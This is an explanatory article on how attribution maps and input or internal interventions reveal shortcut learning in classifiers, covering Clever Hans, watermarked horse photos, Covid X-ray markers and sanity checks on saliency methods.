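# Attribution maps and interventions as evidence that a model is right for the right reason

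## What it means for a classifier to be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "horse" for a photograph or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Developers show the network labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for telling a horse from a car. They then measure how often it is right on examples they held back from training.

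The held-back examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. If the horse photographs in that collection tend to carry a watermark, a network that has learned to detect the watermark will do well on both sets. Its answers are right, but for a reason that fails on horse photographs without a watermark. Researchers look for such reasons by computing attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. They also intervene by changing the suspected feature, or the network's internal activity, and recording what happens to the output.

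### Clever Hans

The problem is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the first years of the twentieth century, tapping out answers to questions in arithmetic, spelling and music with his hoof. His owner, von Osten, believed that the horse worked out the answers himself. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes giving the horse Hans each kind of problem in two versions, one where the questioner knew the answer and one where nobody present did. In the second version, for example, von Osten would whisper one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, and they would ask for the sum. Pfungst alternated the versions so that no one could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or strange surroundings.

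| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Read a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Find a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Count balls on a counting frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In his summary, Pfungst says Hans got 90 to 100 per cent of answers right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 per cent when the questioner didn't. But Hans exceeded 10 per cent in two of the smaller series with uninformed questioners, getting 2 of 10 right in a memory test and 4 of 14 when asked for the weekday of a date. The horse's keeper was standing by during the weekday test and knew those four answers.

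So Hans needed something from the people around him. To find out which sense it came through, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and stood where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans got 2 of 35 trials right (6 per cent) when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89 per cent of 56 trials right when he could. In another 11 trials, it was unclear whether he could see the questioner, because he kept straining to look round. He wore the blinders in all of these trials, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

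Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of 108 trials, it was undecided whether Hans could see the questioner, and he answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Von Osten counted these as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs. An intervention that only partly removes a cue can therefore make the cue look irrelevant.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues first tried to confirm this by observation, timing the questioner and the horse with separate stopwatches. The results were poor for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. His jerk came before the horse's reaction in more than half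 the trials in only three of six series.

Pfungst then made the movements on purpose and confirmed that Hans was responding to them. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked anything.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the name of the horse Clever Hans for models whose correct answers rest on a feature that only happens to go with the right answer in their data. One example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Such a feature is called a shortcut, or spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the tendency to learn shortcuts as common to "learning systems, biological and artificial alike".

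Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. They also explain that ordinary testing misses this failure because the validation and test examples often contain the same accidental correlation as the training examples, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere.

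A correct answer that rests on a shortcut resembles what philosophers call a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified and true, but true by luck. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock reading 8:14 may be right only because it happens to be 8:14. Because of such cases, few epistemologists now accept that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, notes one difference: reading a clock is a good method and the luck comes from the clock being broken, whereas when a classifier diagnoses Covid partly from the space above a patient's shoulders, the luck comes from the method itself.

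### Three questions about a feature

Someone who says that a classifier "uses" a watermark may mean any of three things, and can easily offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

They may mean that the watermark is associated with the answer in the data. This is a fact about the dataset, and anyone can check it by counting watermarks, without running a model. An association makes it possible for a model to learn a shortcut, but it does not show that the model learned it. Hans's correct answers normally followed a question, and von Osten was sure that the horse needed one, even if the questioner only spoke it inwardly. Pfungst got equally good answers without asking a question in any form, so the tapping did not depend on the question.

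Saying that a classifier is right for the wrong reason may mean that its output depends on a feature such as a watermark. Reliance here means that the output would change if that feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy is a poor guide to reliance because the cases that would reveal it may be rare. Vandenburgh's example is a model that tells gulls from warblers by the presence of water. It could be very accurate in the wild, where the correlation mostly holds, but it would still call a warbler in front of a lake a gull. A good model may also rely on a feature that has no association with the answer, called a suppressor, to cancel noise in another feature.

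Saying that a classifier was right for the wrong reason may also mean that the watermark decided this particular prediction. A model that generally relies on a feature can still reach a given answer without it. The horse Clever Hans relied on head movements, but he also tended to tap 3, which made up a sixth of the wrong answers he gave Pfungst. When he tapped 3 and 3 was correct, the head movement may not have influenced his answer.

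In a formal example from Vandenburgh, a model must report the value of x and also receives an irrelevant input y, where both are 0 or 1. It computes a score z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" when z is above 0.5. When x = 1, z is 1.3 if y is 1 and 1 if y is 0, so the model answers "1" either way. When x = 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The score therefore relies on y, but no answer does, and every answer is correct. An attribution map of the score would correctly give y some credit, but a reader who took that as proof of a Clever Hans predictor would be mistaken. Vandenburgh concludes that maps offer only defeasible evidence that something has gone wrong. It also follows that a study should state whether it measured the score or the final answer.

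### The main attribution methods

An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a number for each part of the input. The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one entry per pixel, for example, and f(x) is the model's score for the class of interest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are n unknowns but only one prediction to constrain them, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that could supply the missing constraints. Each method below proposes a different way to supply them.

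The plainest proposal is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers:

aᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The slope for pixel xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ alone changes by a very small amount. A single backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, computes the slopes for all the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues started from linear models, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and treated the network as roughly linear near the given image. To make the map, they took the absolute values of the slopes and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

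Suppose a horse detector computes h + 3t, where h is 1 if the picture contains a horse and 0 otherwise, and t is the same for a tag in the corner. The gradient is 1 for the horse and 3 for the tag. When both are present, the score is 4. Removing the tag lowers it by 3, and removing the horse lowers it by 1. The attribution map and the intervention both show that the tag counts three times as much as the horse.

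Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value that is actually there:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes multiplying each gradient by its feature value as the natural counterpart of what practitioners already do with linear models, where they inspect each coefficient times its feature value. With h = t = 1, the products are again 1 and 3. The two methods differ on a photograph without a tag. The gradient for the tag is still 3, because adding a tag would raise the score, but the product is 0, because t = 0.

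If the score is instead min(1, 5t), it climbs steeply as the tag becomes visible, reaches 1 at t = 0.2 and stays there. At t = 1 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though the tag alone produces the score and removing it takes the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list gradient times input as a method that can address saturation, but it does not help here, since 1 × 0 is still 0. As Lapuschkin and colleagues point out, methods of this kind, strictly speaking, analyse how the output varies locally and do not explain what made the classifier arrive at it.

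Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed partly for this reason, adds up the slopes along the way instead of taking only the last one. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images this is often a plain black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

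For min(1, 5t) with baseline 0, the slope is 5 over the first fifth of the path and 0 over the rest, so the integral is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The tag gets the full score, the same result as removing it. Attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so when there is only one feature, its attribution must equal the effect of replacing it with its baseline value.

However, the result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of t = 0.5, a faint tag, Integrated Gradients gives 0, because the curve is already flat there.

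SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee, also compares the input with a baseline. It approximates the Shapley value, a rule that economists use for sharing costs. Begin with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their actual values one by one, crediting each with the change in the score at its turn. The result depends on the order, so take the average over all n! possible orders:

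φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [score just after switching i − score just before switching i]

For h + 3t and min(1, 5t), with baseline 0, this matches Integrated Gradients, but the two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole score, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the score rises only when the second feature in the order is added, whichever that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment could settle it. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and nobody can go through all 10,000! orders, so any practical method has to approximate the Shapley value.

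Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works inside the network. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up contributions from the layer below, typically the activity of a lower unit times the weight of the connection. LRP begins with the score at the output and shares it out backwards in proportion to these contributions. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, the rule in Lapuschkin and colleagues is

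Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed into j. At the end the relevance scores of the pixels add up to f(x). In the linear example the contributions are 1 and 3 and the score is 4, so the tag receives three quarters of 4, which is 3.

LRP comes in several versions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one of them, ε-LRP, is equivalent to gradient times input if the network has no bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its sum) and consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive values on and turns negative ones into 0.

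Guided Backpropagation changes what happens at the ReLUs. In an ordinary backward pass, the signal g from the layer above continues downwards through a ReLU if the value z that entered the unit on the forward run was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition:

pass g on if z > 0 and g > 0; otherwise pass on 0

The maps are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. The extra condition discards signals that would lower the unit of interest, so the map cannot show evidence against a class. The rule also doesn't fix saturation. A network can compute min(1, 5t) as 1 − ReLU(1 − 5t). At t = 1 that ReLU's input is −4, so it blocks the signal and the tag scores 0.

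Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Call the k-th grid Aₖ and let it have Z cells. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each grid a weight, the average slope of the class score over its cells, and then add the grids up:

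wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps only the regions with a positive influence on the class score. The Grad-CAM paper used networks that gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and enlarged the grid to the size of the image to combine it with Guided Backpropagation. A grid this coarse can separate a corner of the image from its centre, but it cannot show which stroke of a watermark mattered.

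### Input and internal interventions

In an input intervention, researchers add, remove or replace a feature of the input and measure how the output changes. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image to see which ones the classifier needed. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their attribution maps looked much like maps made this way but took far less computation.

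An internal intervention overwrites or removes part of the network's internal activity during a run, without changing the input. For example, one of the repair methods that Delzer and Bender compare estimates the direction in that activity that goes with a shortcut and projects it out. Activation patching, another internal intervention, copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

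Attribution maps and interventions overlap. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel, and a Shapley value averages the effects of many larger changes. Guided Backpropagation is further from an intervention, because its altered backward pass no longer measures the effect of any small change to the input.

A direct intervention makes a change and measures its effect, which is very close to the definition of reliance, but the result can still mislead. If a model's horse score is max(h, t), where h is 1 when the horse is present, t is 1 when the tag is present, and each is otherwise 0, then an image with both scores 1. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, and only removing both brings it to 0. An experimenter who removed only the tag would find no reliance on it, even though the same model gives a score of 1 to a picture of a car with the tag.

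Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different worry. When experimenters alter pixels, the score may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. Such a picture is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's normal inputs, and internal activity can be off-distribution in the same way. Pfungst could control for the equivalent problem by leaving the blinders on and stepping into view. It is harder to find a matching control for a picture with a grey square in place of the tag.

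## Shortcuts found with attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the shortcut in their horse classifier while comparing two programs that recognised horses almost equally well. Both classified photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a linear model statistics of small edge patterns from the whole picture and from seven parts of it. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the network 81.60%, where 100% means ranking every horse picture above all the others. Over all 20 classes the network led by 72% to 60%, so horses looked like one of the older program's strengths.

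### The source tag on the horse photographs

In the LRP maps for the network, most of the relevance fell on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it was concentrated on a line of copyright text in the lower left corner, which came from an online library of horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found this text on about a fifth of the horse images in the benchmark. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the text.

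They then edited pictures to test the suspicion. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly detected no horse in it until they pasted the tag into the corner. This second edit is more convincing because erasing something can lower a score just by damaging the picture, but damage is unlikely to make a classifier detect a horse in a picture of a car.

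Those demonstrations used individual pictures. To measure the tag's effect across the whole collection, the researchers split the horse test images into those with the tag and those without. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network's results.

Splitting a test set like this can mislead, though. Both programs also did better on horse pictures that contained show-jumping hurdles, but this doesn't establish that both relied on the hurdles. Such pictures tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that may be easy to recognise. In the maps, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance fell on the hurdles and the network's on the horse and the rider's knees. The maps separated two explanations that the accuracy figures could not. The conclusion that the network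 does not rely on hurdles still rests on maps alone, without a test that edits the hurdles out of the pictures.

The Fisher vector classifier used a similar shortcut for boats. Its maps gave positive relevance to the water and often negative relevance to the boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues blame the image collection, which is small and not very varied, and the classifier's use of separate statistics for fixed parts of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something usually appears at the bottom. Other researchers have since re-examined the watermark finding in a controlled experiment.

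### Sorting a whole collection of maps

Someone had to look at the right map to notice the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to make such discoveries depend less on luck. It sorts the maps for a whole class into groups and shows a person a few examples from each.

The first step is to compute an LRP map for every image of the class. The second is to shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that maps of different shapes become comparable. The third step links each map to the maps most like it:

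wᵢⱼ = 1 if map i is among the k nearest neighbours of map j, or the other way round; otherwise 0

They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps. From the table of links W they formed the matrix L = D − W, where D has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In practice they used a rescaled version of L. The eigenvalues of L, numbers that summarise its structure, show how many groups there are. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, L has exactly one zero eigenvalue per group. For instance, four maps in two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which turn the extra zeros into small positive numbers. The fourth step is therefore to look for several small eigenvalues followed by a sudden jump, called an eigengap. A person then inspects the groups.

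For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and SpRAy separated four strategies:

- horse and rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- the source tag in wide pictures

The second and fourth are presumably the same strategy, which the method split because the tag lands in different cells of the grid. The same analysis found only one group in the raw photographs and only one in the network's maps. The grouping therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures, not from their general appearance.

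SpRAy also revealed a pattern that people had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. A small group of the maps for "aeroplane" showed relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in a clear sky, this adds plain blue bands above and below.

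To test whether the bands mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the image, cropping it, or filling the bands with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or random colours did. Noise bands are off-distribution, so that result alone would prove little. But on pictures of other things, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. This is hard to explain unless the network relies on the bands to some degree. That reliance seems modest, since the researchers add that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes.

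Researchers also applied LRP to networks that play Atari games. In Video Pinball, the relevance of the flippers fell as training went on. Recordings of the play showed that the program nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch, and it never needed the flippers. In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks, and LRP relevance moved to the tunnel as the networks learned to do this. Gradient maps of the same networks never marked the tunnel, so someone who used only gradients would have missed the change.

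### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. A network could then use any systematic difference between the sources to tell the two classes apart. They built a dataset the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. For comparison, they built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

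The first warning in this case was that networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on new images from that dataset and badly on the other, even though both sources of the Spanish images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations, but the gap remained when they used simpler models and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it.

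The drop showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. To find it, they computed maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case Covid-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

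DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and recorded the change in log odds, the logarithm of the predicted probability of Covid-19 divided by the probability of its absence. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and about four raised the negative image's log odds as much. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where positive images tend to have them. This raised the log odds by 6.57, more than nearly all random patches did.

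The random patches partly solve the problem of off-distribution edits. Pasting in any patch disturbs the picture, so any effect beyond that of a random patch must come from the marker's content.

They also trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, which suggests that the X-rays contained real signs of disease to learn, but they also changed the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. Because the networks made these changes together, the test cannot show how much each one contributed to the new diagnosis.

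Testing on another hospital's images can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If either is correlated with Covid-19 in both places, a classifier can rely on it and still pass the external test. Patient positioning did differ between images with and without Covid-19 in the same way in both datasets. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

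### Shortcuts in models that learn without labels

Many image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained, usually without labels for the developer's task. The developer keeps the model's representation, the list of numbers it computes for each image, and trains only a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the representation can then pass to every classifier built on it.

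Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts before choosing a task. With no class score to explain, they explained why a model represents two images x and x′ as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′), where Φₖ is the k-th number in the representation. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on each of these numbers and combines the results for part i of one image and part j of the other:

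Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ (relevance of part i for Φₖ(x)) × (relevance of part j for Φₖ(x′))

The first model tested, PubMedCLIP, was trained on medical images and their captions. For pairs of Covid-positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed the similarity of their representations to text on the images. A classifier built on these representations reached 88.6% accuracy, with the two classes weighted equally. Its negative test images came from two sources. It classified all 45 from one source correctly but labelled 40% of the 25 from the other as positive. This fits a reliance on text, which differed between the sources, but it would also fit a reliance on any other difference between them.

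Kauffmann and colleagues compared three general models with an ordinary network trained on labels. CLIP learns to match images with captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. For pairs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to a logo in the corner for CLIP, and to the truck for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The researchers then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures of eight kinds of truck. For pairs of fish pictures, BiLRP attributed the similarity to the people holding the fish for all three models, so the researchers also measured accuracy separately on fish pictures with and without people, which was a weaker test than inserting the logo.

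| Accuracy (%) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo lowered performance by more than a point only for CLIP, as expected from the maps. Most of CLIP's mistakes were also of the expected kind. In 55.1% of them, it now classified a truck as a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

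The fish results are less clear. Most of the models did no better on pictures without people, although Kauffmann and colleagues cite the drop on pictures with people as evidence of a shortcut. Only Barlow Twins was clearly worse when people were present. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence. More than 70% of the errors that SimCLR and Barlow Twins made on pictures with people fell into the six classes where people were most common in the original data, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

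They also examined a simple fault detector for factory products, which flags a picture if its pixels are far from those of every faultless example. It did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alerts) of 0.92. An LRP analysis that split each picture into coarse and fine patterns showed that part of the score came from fine patterns such as wood grain and the hairs of a toothbrush. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, F1 fell to 0.80 on the same products, and the share of faults the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

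### Signals that people cannot judge by eye

Shortcuts are harder to recognize in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, than in a horse photo with a copyright line, because it is much less obvious which parts of an EEG a model should use. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied LRP to LaBraM, a network trained on 2,500 hours of EEG. They started with a task that had a known answer, detecting heartbeats. The heart's electrical field leaks into an EEG, most strongly at the electrodes nearest the heart. When they trained the network on this task, LRP put the relevance on the nearest electrode in every run.

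Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues then trained the network to tell whether volunteers were clenching, or imagining clenching, the left or the right fist. Of five runs, two exceeded 70% accuracy on new people and three stayed near chance. In the failed runs, the relevance lay mostly on electrodes near the eyes. Each instruction had appeared as a target on the left or right of a screen, so the researchers suspect that these networks learned from eye movements. In the successful runs, the relevance lay more towards the temples, but closer to brain areas linked with the face and eyes than to those for the hand.

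To test the second suspicion, the researchers removed ten electrodes near the temples and retrained the network 20 times. Median accuracy was 53.0%, against 73.6% for 20 runs with all the electrodes (p = 0.028). This shows that those electrodes help a network learn the task. It doesn't directly show what the original networks relied on, because a network trained without those electrodes may learn something different. More direct evidence comes from a test on the best of the original runs, in which replacing the signals of the most relevant electrodes one after another changed the output 7.6 times as much as replacing those of randomly chosen electrodes.

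Neither test concerned the eye electrodes in the failed runs, the study's main example of Clever Hans behaviour. The explanation is also a little puzzling. If the volunteers all looked towards the target, eye movements should have predicted the answer for new people too, but these networks were near chance on new people, so an ordinary test had already shown that they failed. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues warn that reading such maps is open to subjective bias.

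People may also be unable to see a shortcut in an image. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that replaces the human reader with a statistical comparison of three models. The first is the model under test. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the answers. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

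OSCAR divides each attribution map into regions and ranks them by average importance. Each model's profile consists of the median rank of each region over the test images. OSCAR then uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced model's profile predicts from the profiles of the tested model and the model that predicts sex, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the tested model differs from the balanced model by favouring the same regions as the model that predicts sex.

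Achara and colleagues created the shortcut by skewing the training data. Their set of 10,000 celebrity photographs had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. They skewed a set of chest X-rays in the same way, so that fluid around the lungs was associated with the patient's sex, and did much the same with a smaller set of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. With one standard network and Grad-CAM maps, the correlations were about 0.96 for the photographs, 0.91 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. As they added more of the rare combinations, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs, while accuracy rose for the group the network classified least accurately.

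In the photographs, a person's gender could be read from the model's internal activity almost equally well whether the training data was skewed (0.982) or balanced (0.972), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A search for gender information inside the network would therefore have found it in both models, although the one trained on balanced data did far better on the group with the worst results.

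The evidence so far is correlational, and two models can favour the same region for different reasons, so Achara and colleagues also intervened inside the network. Just before the final classification step, they applied weights that turned down activity from suspect regions and turned up activity from regions that the balanced model favoured. For the photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 20.79% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of those weights left it at about 21% on average. A second network improved only from 17.19% to 37.99%. For the X-rays, one network gained about four points and the other lost one, perhaps because fluid around the lungs does not always appear in the same place.

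OSCAR needs labels for the attribute it tests, so it can be used to check a suspicion about sex but would not have found the source tag in the horse images. It also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a given region shows roughly the same thing in each.

### Misses and false alarms

None of these studies shows how often maps miss a shortcut. People had already looked at maps that showed the padding in the aeroplane pictures, but it was noticed only because someone later sorted the maps by computer. Nobody knows how many other shortcuts remain in the same two models. To count misses, researchers would need models whose shortcuts they knew beforehand. The skewed datasets in OSCAR come close, but the researchers also told the method which attribute to look for.

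False alarms are at least as hard to count from case reports, because an unfounded suspicion is probably less publishable than a confirmed shortcut. Many suspicions also stay unresolved. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows Grad-CAM maps of correct Covid-19 predictions that highlight the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Gradient maps of the same model also highlight heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which the paper describes as "possibly representing reliance" on shortcuts. The model may use the wires because sicker patients are more likely to have them. Or the gradient method may mark thin, high-contrast lines in any X-ray, whatever the model has learned.

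## Randomization checks on attribution maps

An attribution method might highlight the wires in a chest X-ray regardless of what the network has learned. One can test this by computing the map again for a network with the same architecture that has learned nothing. If the wires stand out just as much, the map isn't evidence that the trained network relies on them. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea and called them sanity checks.

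### Random weights and shuffled labels

One test replaces a trained network's weights with small random numbers and recomputes the attribution map for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues started with the top layer (the one nearest the output) and worked down, recomputing the map at each step, until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In another version, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

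The other test compares the maps of networks trained on the true labels with those of networks trained on shuffled labels. The researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They trained new networks on the shuffled labels until these got more than 95% of the training examples right. A network can only do this by memorizing the examples, and these networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a network were retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

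They used several measures to compare pairs of maps. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by score. They computed this correlation for both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. To check the measures, they compared the maps of 50 images to random noise, and every measure came out close to 0.

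| Method | After randomizing weights from the top down | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Stays the same | Changes somewhat but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs scramble, visible outline stays | Signs change, visible outline stays |

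Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also stayed the same when the weights changed. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

The published result for Guided Backpropagation is somewhat too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) got different maps and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers changed. The bug may also have affected the bone X-ray example. But Sixt and colleagues also found that the Guided Backpropagation map stays identical when only the last layer is random, even though that layer decides which class the network chooses.

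Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues say it passes, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were about as high as those of Guided Backpropagation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) explains such results by low resolution, since coarse maps look structurally alike before and after randomization.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked very similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often fall on the object that a classifier should recognise, so someone who expects the network to rely on a bird in the image will find the bird's outline convincing.

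Even the plain gradient can highlight edges. The researchers showed this for a tiny network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a flat region, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map. The gradient passed the test on Inception v3, but this example is a reason not to assume it would pass on every network.

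### Why the outline stays when the signs change

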